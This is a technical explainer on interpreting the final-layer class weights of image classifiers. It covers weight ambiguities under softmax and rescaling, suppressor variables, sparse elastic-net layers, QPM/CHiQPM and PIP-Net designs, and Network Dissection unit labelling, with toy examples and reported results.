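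Weights that sum to zero have a definite meaning, but it depends on the list of classes. The kitchen weight of −0.5 means that a response from "bed" raises the kitchen logit by 0.5 less than it raises the average logit. If the list also contained "hotel room" and "dormitory", and "bed" raised their logits as much as it raises the bedroom logit, the average would be 0.6 higher. The bedroom weight would then be 0.9 and the kitchen weight −1.1, even though the unit and the photographs of bedrooms and kitchens had not changed.

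Even in the zero-sum version, a unit with a negative weight for a class can still raise that class's probability. Suppose "sky" has a pooled value of 1 in a picture and the other two units have a value of 0. The logits are −1, −1 and 2, and kitchen gets 4.5%. If "bed" also rises to 1, the logits become 0.5, −1.5 and 1, and kitchen gets 4.9%. Kitchen's probability rises because "bed" lowers its logit by 0.5 but lowers beach's by 1, and beach held most of the probability. In general, a small rise in a unit's pooled value makes a class more probable if the unit's weight for that class exceeds its average weight over all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability.

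### Units without a common scale

ReLU makes the sizes of weights ambiguous in a second way. Doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output. If we double all the numbers in the "bed" filter, including its bias, the unit's whole activation map doubles, and so does the map's average or maximum. Halving the unit's class weights then restores every logit. In the flat, the unit's contribution to "bedroom" becomes 0.75 × 4 instead of 1.5 × 2, which is 3 either way. If later layers also use the unit, their weights on it must be halved too.

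Each unit can be rescaled by any positive factor, so one could put the units that count for "bedroom" in any order of weight without changing any prediction. Rescaling cannot change a weight's sign. The activations alone are no better a guide than the size of the weights, since *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can also put units in any order of variance. Rescaling does not change the product of a unit's variance and the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

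This ambiguity matters to engineers who compress networks by deleting the smallest weights, because rescaling a unit changes which weights are smallest. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes a criterion that rescaling doesn't affect. On ResNets trained on ImageNet, it only matched the accuracy of deleting the smallest weights, which suggests that weight sizes are still informative at the scales ordinary training produces.

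The usual remedy is to standardise. For each unit, one takes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of its pooled value over the training images, subtracts the first and divides by the second. Any classifier can be rewritten in these terms:

$$w_{ck}F_k = (w_{ck}\,\sigma_k)\,\frac{F_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k} + w_{ck}\,\mu_k$$

The last term is the same for every image, so it becomes part of the class's bias. The new weight, $w_{ck}\sigma_k$, is the change in the logit when the unit's pooled value rises by one standard deviation. Doubling the unit's values doubles $\sigma_k$ and halves $w_{ck}$, so the product does not change.

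Wong and colleagues standardise the units' outputs before they fit their classifiers, which also makes the penalty fairer. A unit with twice the output needs only half the weight for the same effect, so its squared penalty is a quarter as large. Without standardising, training would favour units merely because their outputs are large.

Standardised weights can understate the effect of units that rarely respond. Suppose a unit has a pooled value of 10 in one image out of 1,000 and zero in the rest. Its standard deviation is about 0.32, so a weight of 1 becomes a standardised weight of 0.32. In the one image where it responds, it still adds 10 to the logit. A unit that responds to a single ImageNet class is about this rarely active, since each class makes up roughly a thousandth of the images.

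NeuroView uses a sigmoid to keep its codes between 0 and 1, so changing a class weight can't exactly offset a rescaling of the weighted sum behind a code. Doubling the sum from 2 to 4 raises the code only from 0.88 to 0.98, and no single change of weight would compensate at every value. Near zero, however, the sigmoid is almost a straight line. Doubling the sum from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the code from 0.550 to 0.599, which nearly doubles its distance from 0.5, so halving the class weight and adjusting the bias would give almost the same logits as before.

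The codes may also vary over very different ranges. If one unit's pooled code stays between 0.45 and 0.50 on all images, a weight of 4 can move the logit by at most 0.2. A unit whose code runs from 0.1 to 0.9 can move it by up to 0.8 with a weight of 1.

In NeuroView, even the sign of a unit's contribution to the logit depends on the baseline from which its code is measured. A weighted sum of zero gives a code of 0.5, so a code of zero does not mean "no response". For example, a unit with a weight of −2 and a code of 0.05 is almost entirely off. It contributes −0.1 measured from a code of zero, but −2 × (0.05 − 0.5) = +0.9 measured from 0.5. Both figures are right because the bias absorbs the difference.

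### A large weight for a unit unrelated to the class

Shifts and rescalings do not change the predictions, but when units are correlated, the best possible classifier may need a weight that misrepresents the class.

Suppose the "bed" unit responds to beds and even more strongly to patterned cloth. A "cloth" unit responds only to the cloth, and patterned curtains are just as common in bedrooms as elsewhere.

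| Image | "Bed" unit | "Cloth" unit | "Bed" minus "cloth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, plain curtains | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bed, patterned curtains | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| No bed, plain curtains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No bed, patterned curtains | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The "bed" unit alone gives a higher value to a bedless room with patterned curtains than to a room with a bed and plain curtains. With a weight of 1 on this unit and −1 on the patterned-cloth unit, the classifier gets all four images right. The negative weight subtracts the cloth's effect from the "bed" unit's response. Patterned cloth is not evidence either way about whether the room is a bedroom, but someone reading the weights would conclude that it counts against a bedroom as strongly as a bed counts for one.

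*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) starts from the same arithmetic, applied to brain recordings. One sensor might pick up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another the heartbeat alone. Statisticians call a variable like the second sensor a suppressor, because it has no statistical relation to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another variable.

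A suppressor's weight can also be positive, and larger than that of the informative variable. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have average values of 1.5 and −1.5 on the first channel and the same average on the second. The noise is negatively correlated between the channels. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The output of the best linear classifier has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, and the classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

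Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the formula behind such cases. For two classes with bell-shaped noise of the same form, where only the first variable differs between the classes on average, the best weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two variables and $c$ is its correlation. In Haufe and colleagues' example, $c$ is −0.77 and the standard deviations are 1.01 and 0.39, which gives the ratio of 2. If the noise is positively correlated, as with the curtains, the suppressor's weight has the opposite sign to the informative one. A suppressor that varies little needs a large weight, because a faint copy of the noise has to be multiplied up before it can cancel the original.

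Penalizing the weights helps only partly. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels, in which a distractor was six times as strong as the signal. The correlation between a classifier's weights and the signal's true pattern across the channels was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty on absolute values and 0.76 with a squared penalty. All three classifiers gave large weights to a corner of the grid that contained the distractor and no signal. This happened in one data set after another, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the error. Sparsity does not prevent the error either, since a classifier that uses only two units may use one of them to correct the other.

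They fix this by replacing each weight with the covariance between the unit and the classifier's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. If the four kinds of image in the curtain example are equally common, the covariance is 0.25 for "bed" and 0 for "cloth". In the simulation, patterns obtained this way had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

Covariance has the opposite defect. A "pillow" unit with a weight of exactly zero would still have a high covariance with the bedroom logit, because pillows appear with beds. Covariance shows which units vary with the classifier's output, while the weights show which units produce it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that a feature should be called important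 only if it has that statistical relation. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what bedrooms look like, but an engineer who wants to know why the network rejected a particular bedroom with patterned curtains needs the weight of −1.

Changing the units doesn't show which ones are suppressors. Wilming and colleagues calculated how the error changes when a suppressor's weight is set to zero or its values are shuffled among the images. Both changes make the predictions worse, so the suppressor counts as important under both tests. The model does rely on it, but *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor in the real world would have no effect on the target. For example, taking down the curtains doesn't change whether a room is a bedroom.

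The problem also affects explanations of single predictions by nonlinear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) constructs a case in which the class depends jointly on two variables and a third is only a suppressor. Three standard methods, including the gradient, assigned substantial importance to the third variable. The paper's method, which applies the covariance correction to images close to the one being explained, reduced that importance to almost zero. It uses the covariance with the model's output instead of the true label, because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

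These studies show that class weights *can* mislead in this way, but they used formulas, brain data and artificial images, so they don't measure how often this happens in networks trained on photographs. Wong and colleagues found a possible case in BERT, a language model. The internal feature with the second-highest weight for positive sentiment responded to words with a negative meaning. Cancellation would explain this, but so would a feature that responds to several unrelated things.

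### Units that share weight

A large network may have several units that respond to beds. If two units have identical pooled values, only the sum of their weights affects the logit. A total of 1.5 could be 0.75 and 0.75, 1.5 and 0, or 3.5 and −2. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses this to build networks that differ internally but compute the same function, by duplicating a unit and giving each copy half of the original outgoing weights.

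The squared penalty again favors one version, here the equal split. If the weights total 1.5, their squares add up to 2.25 when one unit has all the weight and 1.125 when the two share it equally. Friedman and colleagues note that with $k$ identical units, a squared penalty gives each one $1/k$ of the weight it would get alone. A penalty on absolute values is the same for 1.5 + 0 and 0.75 + 0.75, and in practice it tends to keep one of several highly correlated units and drop the rest.

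Both outcomes distort a ranking. If four units share the bed's weight, each has 0.375, and a single "lamp" unit with 0.5 ranks first, although the bed units together have three times its weight. If one unit takes all the weight, the other three look irrelevant, though the weight might have gone to one of them with slightly different training images. Wong and colleagues' sentiment classifier shows how much duplication there can be. It classified 91.5% of the texts correctly with all of BERT's features and 91.3% without the five highest-weighted ones. With only those five, it got 53.1% right, hardly better than guessing.

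Real units are rarely exact copies, and the small difference between two similar units may help the classification. If two units both respond to beds and the second also responds to sofas, a large positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second can separate bedrooms from living rooms. The second unit then has a negative weight for "bedroom" even though it responds to beds.

### Differences and centred contributions

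Comparing two classes removes the ambiguity from softmax, because adding the same amount to a unit's weights for all classes doesn't change the difference between any two of them. The bedroom weight minus the kitchen weight is 2 for "bed", 0 for "sky" and −2 for "stove". Each difference is the change in the log-odds of bedroom versus kitchen when the unit's pooled value rises by 1. Both classes have a weight of −1 for "sky", so sky lowers both scores equally and doesn't help tell them apart. *Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2023) describes the standard approach in statistics, which is to pick one class as a reference and report every other class's coefficients as contrasts with it.

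Differences still depend on the scale of the unit. To remove that too, one can multiply the weight by how much more the unit responds to the class than to images in general:

$$G_{ck} = w_{ck}\,\bigl(\bar F_{k\mid c} - \bar F_k\bigr)$$

Here $\bar F_{k\mid c}$ is the unit's average pooled value over images of class $c$, and $\bar F_k$ is its average over all images. This is a contribution with the average image as its baseline, or *centred contribution*. With some invented averages for the toy network, the figures for "bedroom" are:

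| Unit | Bedroom weight | Average in bedrooms | Average in all images | Centred contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | +1.65 |
| Sky | −1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| Stove | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

All three are positive, because the lack of sky and stoves also helps identify a bedroom. They add up to 2.35, which is exactly how much higher the bedroom logit is on an average bedroom than on an average image. Doubling a unit's output and halving its weights does not change the last column. Adding a constant to the output has no effect either, so NeuroView's code of 0.5 for a silent filter no longer causes a problem. Units that share weight still split their contribution, but one can add up the contributions of all the bed units.

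Adding the same amount to the "bed" unit's weight for every class would still change the first row. To prevent this, one can first subtract each unit's average weight over the classes, or compare two classes by multiplying the difference in a unit's weights by the difference in its average responses. If the average responses in kitchens are 0.2 for "bed" and 1.4 for "stove", then "bed" contributes 2 × (1.8 − 0.2) = 3.2 to separating bedrooms from kitchens, "stove" contributes −2 × (0.1 − 1.4) = 2.6, and "sky" contributes nothing.

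A suppressor also gets a centred contribution of zero, since its average response is the same in every class. In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, but the class averages differ by 3 and 0, so the centred contributions are in the ratio 3 to 0. The centred contribution is closely linked to their covariance method. Gjølbye and colleagues give the classifier's weights in that example as the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages, so multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix recovers that difference. But the centred contribution also keeps the weight as a factor, so the "pillow" unit, whose weight is zero, still gets zero.

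A unit has a negative centred contribution to "bedroom" if it responds more to bedrooms than to other images but has a negative weight for that class, or if it responds less to bedrooms but has a positive weight. We would expect this if the unit was trained to correct another unit, so such units are worth examining more closely.

A centred contribution of zero doesn't make a unit safe to remove. The "cloth" unit gets zero for "bedroom", but without it, a bedless room with patterned curtains outscores a plain room with a bed, 3 to 1.

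## Can a class be decided by only a few units?

The last layer of a ResNet-50 gives each ImageNet class 2,048 weights, hardly any of which are exactly zero. Nobody can weigh up that many numbers to find out what counts towards a class such as "quill", so the natural shortcut is to read only the ten largest. Wong and colleagues tested how much of the classifier this shortcut captures. When they kept the ten weights with the largest absolute values for each class and set the other 2,038 to zero, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. When they instead set only those ten to zero, accuracy was 55.2%. Each small weight has a negligible effect alone, but together the small weights classify almost as accurately as the ten largest.

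To fix this, they keep the units unchanged and replace the last layer with a sparse classifier, in which most class weights are exactly zero.

### The elastic net

Wong and colleagues run the training images through the frozen network, record the pooled values and standardise them. They then fit a linear classifier with a penalty called the elastic net. For a single numerical target, the weights $\beta_k$ and the bias $\beta_0$ are those that minimise

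$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_k x_{ik}\beta_k\Bigr)^2+\lambda\Bigl[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_k\beta_k^2+\alpha\sum_k|\beta_k|\Bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $x_{ik}$ is the standardised value of unit $k$ in image $i$, and $y_i$ is the target. The first term measures how badly the classifier fits the data. With several classes, the usual softmax loss, the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the correct class, replaces the squared error. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the fit, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the squares and the absolute values of the weights.

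The absolute values in the penalty make some weights exactly zero. A squared penalty pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks, and the weight rarely reaches zero. An absolute-value penalty pulls as strongly on a weight of 0.01 as on a weight of 1, so a unit keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. After each step that improves the fit, the solver moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any weight that would cross zero to zero. If the amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4, −0.5 becomes −0.4, and 0.05 becomes 0.

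The squared part shrinks the remaining weights by a constant factor. It mainly serves to make highly correlated units share weight, so that they tend to enter the classifier together. Wong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99 in a speed test, so the absolute-value part dominates.

There is no single correct value of $\lambda$. The solver begins with one so large that every weight is zero, then lowers it in small steps to a thousandth of that value, using each solution as the starting point for the next. This produces a path of 100 classifiers, which go from using no units to using nearly all of them. The order in which units enter the path can serve as a ranking, and Wong and colleagues found that units entering early looked closer in meaning to the class than later ones. Computing the path for all of ImageNet took about six hours on one graphics card. For the 50,000 small images of CIFAR-10,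 their solver took 33 minutes, while an older one took nearly 13 hours.

To choose one classifier from the path, they set aside a tenth of the training images and took the sparsest classifier whose accuracy on those images was within 5% of the best. The 5% limit is a convention, and a stricter one would give every class a longer list of units.

### How much the short lists capture

On ImageNet, about 20 to 30 units per class were enough for 72.2% accuracy, less than two points below the dense layer. The table shows results for the same test with the ten largest weights on both kinds of layer. Its second network is a ResNet with more units per layer, and its third is adversarially trained, meaning its training images contained small changes designed to make it fail.

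| Network and images | Dense, all weights | Dense, ten largest | Dense, without those ten | Sparse, all weights | Sparse, ten largest | Sparse, without those ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Wide ResNet, ImageNet | 77.1% | 72.4% | 48.8% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 0.9% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |
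| ResNet-50, Places-10 | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

In the sparse layer of the ordinary ResNet-50, reading ten weights per class covers nearly everything that matters to accuracy. Ten weights cover less in the adversarially trained network, whose sparse layer loses 14 points of accuracy when cut to ten weights per class.

Places-10, the set of ten scene classes, is an exception. The dense layer's ten largest weights reach 83.6% accuracy there, slightly more than all 2,048, and the other 2,038 weights alone reach 81.2%. Telling a ski slope from a laundromat is easy, and many units evidently hold the information needed, so the ten largest weights give a sufficient account of the decision but not the only one. The sparse classifier reaches 77.4%, less than the truncated dense layer, because its selection rule trades accuracy for fewer weights.

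The shortcut can also work on harder tasks. In the wide ResNet, keeping only the ten largest dense weights preserves 72.4 of 77.1 points on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each network therefore has to be checked to see whether its dense layer can be read from the largest weights alone, which takes minutes.

The new classifier uses the original units, but it may classify a given picture for different reasons than the original layer does, even though their accuracy is similar.

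### Guessing the model's choice

A short list is useful only if people can understand the units on it. Wong and colleagues tested this with paid online workers, using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose sparse layer had about 39 units per class and 57.7% accuracy. They chose an adversarially trained network because synthetic pictures of what excites its units are easier to recognise than those from an ordinary network.

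Each task concerned one of 100 ImageNet classes, which the workers weren't told. They saw pictures of five patterns, one for each of five units that the model used for the class, with the units' weights on a scale from 0 to 100. They then picked which of three photographs best matched the patterns. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for the hidden class, regardless of what the photograph showed. In the model's ranking of all test images for that class, one photograph was in the top 0.01%, one between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one between the 90th and 95th. There were 1,000 tasks for each layer. Up to five workers did each task, and a vote weighted by confidence decided the answer.

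The workers found the right photograph in 63.0% of tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer, where random guessing would give 33.3%. They could have got some of these right by recognising the object and picking a typical photograph of it. But when the right answer was a photograph of some other class, they still found it in 57.3% of tasks with the sparse layer and 30.6% with the dense layer.

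The study shows that the sparse explanation is more useful, but not exactly why. The five units were drawn at random from those with more than 5% of the class's largest weight. In the sparse layer, five out of 39 units cover a fair part of a decision. In the dense layer, many more units presumably exceed that threshold, so five cover less, and the workers might have failed even if each pattern had been perfectly clear. The score of 63% is also modest, given that the choice was among three pictures the model ranked far apart and the network was selected for its readable units.

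### When one unit is the class

Weights can also be too sparse to explain a class. The PyTorch library distributes two trained versions of ResNet-50, and Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, applied the elastic net to both. The older version reached 58% accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 units per class, and the newer one reached 66% with 1.1 units per class. A single unit per class explains almost nothing, because that unit has become a detector for the class. The weights for "quill", for example, would only point to a quill unit, and wouldn't describe how the earlier layers recognize a quill.

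Norrenbrock and colleagues avoid this by limiting the total number of units as well as the number per class. They usually use 50 units in all and five per class, because people can comfortably keep five things in mind at once. They test mainly on CUB-2011, which has photographs of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models. Fifty units are too few for each bird species to have its own, so each unit has to serve 20 species on average. On ImageNet, each serves an average of 100 classes.

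Such a limit lowers accuracy sharply if the units stay frozen. With five units per class, the elastic net alone reaches only 58.0% on ImageNet, and it still uses 1,627 different units. *Take 5* (2023) introduced the SLDD-Model, which selects 50 units from a trained network and fits the sparse layer with Wong and colleagues' solver. It then holds that layer fixed and retrains the rest of the network, so that the units adapt to their few connections. Accuracy on ImageNet rises to 72.7%.

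Q-SENN keeps only the largest weights, five per class on average, and sets each to plus or minus the same number, so that a unit counts for a class, against it, or not at all. It then alternates several times between choosing these weights and retraining the units. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a dog, which might be positive for "four-legged", neutral for colour, and negative for "feline" if the dataset also has cats.

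### QPM and CHiQPM

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, went further and allowed only the weights 0 and 1. Every class gets exactly five units, and its logit is the sum of their values. An optimisation program chooses the units and the assignments together, by maximising

$$\sum_{c,k} a_{ck}\,w_{ck}\,s_k-\sum_{k,l} r_{kl}\,s_k s_l+\sum_k b_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if unit $k$ is among the 50 and 0 otherwise, and $w_{ck}$ is 1 if class $c$ uses it. The number $a_{ck}$ is the correlation between the unit's pooled value and membership of the class, $r_{kl}$ measures how similar two units are in this respect, and $b_k$ favours units that respond in a small part of the image. No two classes may have the same five units. After the program has finished, which took up to four hours for the birds and about 11 for ImageNet, the network trains again with the assignments fixed.

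QPM's use of correlation affects how it handles suppressors. The "cloth" unit in the patterned-curtains example has zero correlation with "bedroom", so assigning it to that class would have no benefit in QPM. The later training can instead change the "bed" unit so that it responds less to cloth.

Any two classes are easy to compare because all classes have the same number of equal weights. In one ImageNet model, Rottweiler and Doberman share four units and differ only in a fifth, which responds to the head. As their shared units would suggest, the model confuses the two breeds when the head is hidden.

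Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, made such pairs more common by requiring many similar classes to share four of their five units. They also added a training term that rewards all five units of the correct class for responding, and a ReLU that sets weak responses to zero. The table gives the accuracy that Norrenbrock and colleagues report for these classifiers on top of a ResNet-50. PIP-Net is a related design from another group.

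| Classifier | Birds | Cars | ImageNet | Units in use | Units per class | Class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 2,048 | 2,048 | any |
| Elastic net, frozen units | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% | 809 (birds), 807 (cars), 1,627 (ImageNet) | 5 | any |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 86.5% | – | 731 (birds), 669 (cars) | 12 (birds), 11 (cars) | zero or positive |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% | 50 | 5 | any |
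| Q-SENN | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% | 50 | 5 | one size, either sign |
| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 50 | 5 | 0 or 1 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% | 50 | 5 | 0 or 1 |

So five units can decide an ImageNet class with a drop of 0.8 points, if the final training is allowed to change the units. In the bird models, the units did change: the average correlation between a unit's values before and after that training was 0.86 for QPM and 0.78 for CHiQPM. As with NeuroView, the lists therefore describe a new network and are poor evidence about the ResNet-50 it came from.

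When every weight is fixed at 1, all differences in importance among a class's units come from how strongly each unit responds. A class with five equal weights may still depend mostly on two of its units, and only the units' values on real images would show this.

Norrenbrock and colleagues measured properties such as how cleanly a unit's values split into "on" and "off", but left testing whether people understand the units to future work. They also found that a unit can have several meanings. One QPM unit separated the Bronzed Cowbird, which has a red eye, from the otherwise similar Shiny Cowbird. The unit responded strongly to a red eye when only these two species were compared, but this link largely disappeared across all 200 species because the unit also responded to other things in other birds. The problem is likely to be worse on ImageNet, where one unit serves about 100 classes.

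### Only positive evidence

QPM and CHiQPM have no negative class weights. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) had already imposed the same restriction, for reasons beyond brevity. Each PIP-Net unit stands for a "prototype", a visual pattern illustrated by patches of training images. At every position, a softmax across the units ideally gives one unit a value near 1 and the others values near 0. Maximum pooling then scores each prototype's presence in the image between 0 and 1. The last layer multiplies these scores by zero or positive weights and adds them up.

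Nauta and colleagues compare the result to a scoring sheet, on which each pattern found adds points to certain classes and none takes points away. If the picture shows both a cat and a dog, both can score highly. If it shows neither, all the scores stay near zero and the classifier can abstain, treating the picture as unfamiliar. Negative weights would make low scores ambiguous, because a score near zero could also mean that strong evidence against a class had cancelled strong evidence for it. ProtoPNet, an earlier design, has this problem in an extreme form. According to *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024), it links each prototype to its own class with a weight of 1 and to every other class with a weight of −0.5.

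*Beyond $L_2$* (2026) points out that the short list of prototypes with nonzero weights for the predicted class completely determines that class's score. To prove that no other class could have won, one must also bound what the remaining prototypes might have added. The competition at each position helps, since if one prototype takes 0.9 of a patch, all the others together can take at most 0.1.

None of this makes the prototypes meaningful. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often come across PIP-Net prototypes whose meaning is unclear. PIP-Net also has 731 units for 200 bird classes, enough for some units to detect only a single class, which the limit of 50 units rules out. Norrenbrock and colleagues found some units with 99% of their activation on one class.

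### What is lost without negative weights

A softmax classifier without negative weights can still take account of evidence against a class. Adding the same amount to a unit's weights for all classes doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so one can remove every negative weight this way. In the toy example, adding 1 to every weight is enough.

| Class | "Bed", before and after | "Sky", before and after | "Stove", before and after | Logit of the flat, before and after |
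|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 1.5 → 2.5 | −1 → 0 | −0.5 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 5.5 |
| Kitchen | −0.5 → 0.5 | −1 → 0 | 1.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 3.5 |
| Beach | −1 → 0 | 2 → 3 | −1 → 0 | −3 → 0 |

All three logits rise by 3, and the flat is still classified as a bedroom with a probability of 0.88. The evidence against a beach is now evidence for every other class. Rewriting a suppressor in the same way leaves it just as misleading. The "cloth" unit can have a weight of +1 for every other class instead of −1 for "bedroom".

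Ruling out negative weights becomes a problem when each class can have only a few weights. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a collection in which every bird has a black beak except one species, whose beak can be any other colour. A single negative weight on a "black beak" unit would describe the exception. Without negative weights, every other species needs a positive one. With 200 species, that takes 199 weights instead of one, and each of those 199 species uses one of its five weights on a feature that hardly distinguishes it from the rest. Any black beak would also raise the scores of 199 classes at once, making it harder to tell an unfamiliar bird from a familiar one.

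Using only positive weights hasn't noticeably hurt results on the collections tested so far. QPM, which has this restriction, beats Q-SENN on birds and cars and trails it by 0.1 points on ImageNet. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sign, since QPM also chooses its units by a different method. For birds, cars and ImageNet objects, the features a class has may be enough to describe it well. Norrenbrock and colleagues concede that other collections might need negative weights.

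QPM doesn't fully exclude negative evidence, either. It standardises its units, so a unit that doesn't respond at all has a value below zero. If the unit's average is 0.2 and its standard deviation 0.4, a response of zero becomes −0.5, and the logit of every class that uses the unit falls by 0.5 compared with an average image. The missing red eye then counts against the Bronzed Cowbird although the unit's weight is positive. CHiQPM's extra ReLU removes this effect by turning every below-average value into zero. Accuracy on birds was 85.3% with the ReLU and the new training term and 84.8% without either, so removing this kind of negative evidence didn't lower accuracy there.

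The clearer loss is that the reader can no longer look up what counts against a class. In the dense toy classifier, the negative weights for "beach" listed what counted against it. A classifier with only positive weights has no such list, so the reader must compare classes instead. For example, the head unit that belongs to the Doberman and not to the Rottweiler counts against a Rottweiler whenever those two are the candidates. For two similar breeds, this comparison is probably more useful than a list of negative weights, but finding what counts against "beach" takes 364 comparisons, one for each other kind of scene.

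## What do the heavily weighted units respond to?

A class weight measures how much a unit counts for or against a class, but not what the unit responds to. If unit 106 has a large weight for "stadium", the weight matrix doesn't show whether the unit responds to grass, crowds or the colour green. The units in the toy network came with names such as "bed" and "stove". In a real network they have only numbers, so someone has to find a name for each unit, and a wrong name will mislead readers even if the weight is correct.

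A person can look at the images that a unit responds to most strongly and judge what they have in common. This takes too long for thousands of units, and two people may name the same unit differently, so researchers have automated the naming.

### Matching units to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treat each unit as if it were a program for outlining one kind of thing in a picture, and measure which kind it outlines best. They first merged several annotated image collections into one, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. People had outlined the objects, parts and materials. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

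The network processes all these images without further training. For each unit $k$, Bau and colleagues collect the values of its activation map at every position in every image and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of values exceed. They enlarge each map to the size of the picture by interpolation and mark the pixels above the threshold. The marked pixels form a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$, which they compare with the region $L_c(x)$ labelled with concept $c$:

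$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The *intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of pixels in both the mask and the labelled region, divided by the number in at least one of them. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the masks of the "bed" unit cover 1,000 pixels in total, beds cover 4,000, and 600 pixels are in both, the IoU is 600 / 4,400, or 0.14. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

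A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks because the 0.5% threshold keeps IoU scores low. If the masks cover 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if every marked pixel lies on the concept. A low score can mean that the unit responds to other things, or only that it marks a small part of the concept's area. Changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors, but Bau and colleagues found that it doesn't change how networks rank by number of detectors.

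The 0.5% threshold has more influence on the labels themselves. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried several thresholds in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a looser threshold both matched the colour brown best. So the label describes what produces a unit's strongest responses, and a weaker response from the "horse" unit may mean only that something is brown.

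The method also can't find a concept that Broden lacks. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "the corner of a room", which is hard to name. A unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools would overlap too little with "chair" to count as a detector, and the method would miss a concept that several units represent jointly.

### Agreement with human raters

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on an AlexNet trained on Places205. Paid online raters saw 15 images with highlights on the patches that most strongly activated a unit, and decided whether a given phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones.

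These percentages cover only the units for which people had found a valid description, 194 of 256 in the last layer. Raters therefore accepted an automatic label for roughly 138 units, just over half of the layer.

In that layer, the automatic labels were worst for texture units. Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels on object units but only 39% on texture units, although they accepted 96% of the human descriptions of texture units. The layer had 23 texture units, so the 39% is a rough figure. In the previous layer, one unit that people had described as responding to windows got the automatic label "chequered". The mistake is understandable, since a window with panes is a grid of squares, but a reader would draw different conclusions from the two labels about how a network recognises a building.

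### Mixing the units at random

Naming single units makes sense only if single units are special, but earlier research had reported that they were no easier to interpret than random weighted sums of units. Such sums can carry the same information. In the toy example, we could replace "bed" and "stove" with two mixtures, (bed + stove)/√2 and (bed − stove)/√2. For the one-room flat, their values are 2.12 and 0.71. Bedroom weights of 0.71 and 1.41 give contributions of 1.5 and 1, which add up to the original logit of 2.5. Every prediction stays the same, but each weight now applies to a mixture of bed and stove instead of to one of them.

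Bau and colleagues did the same with the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet. They applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all 256. A later layer can undo this exactly. After the rotation, the number of different concepts with at least one detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less.

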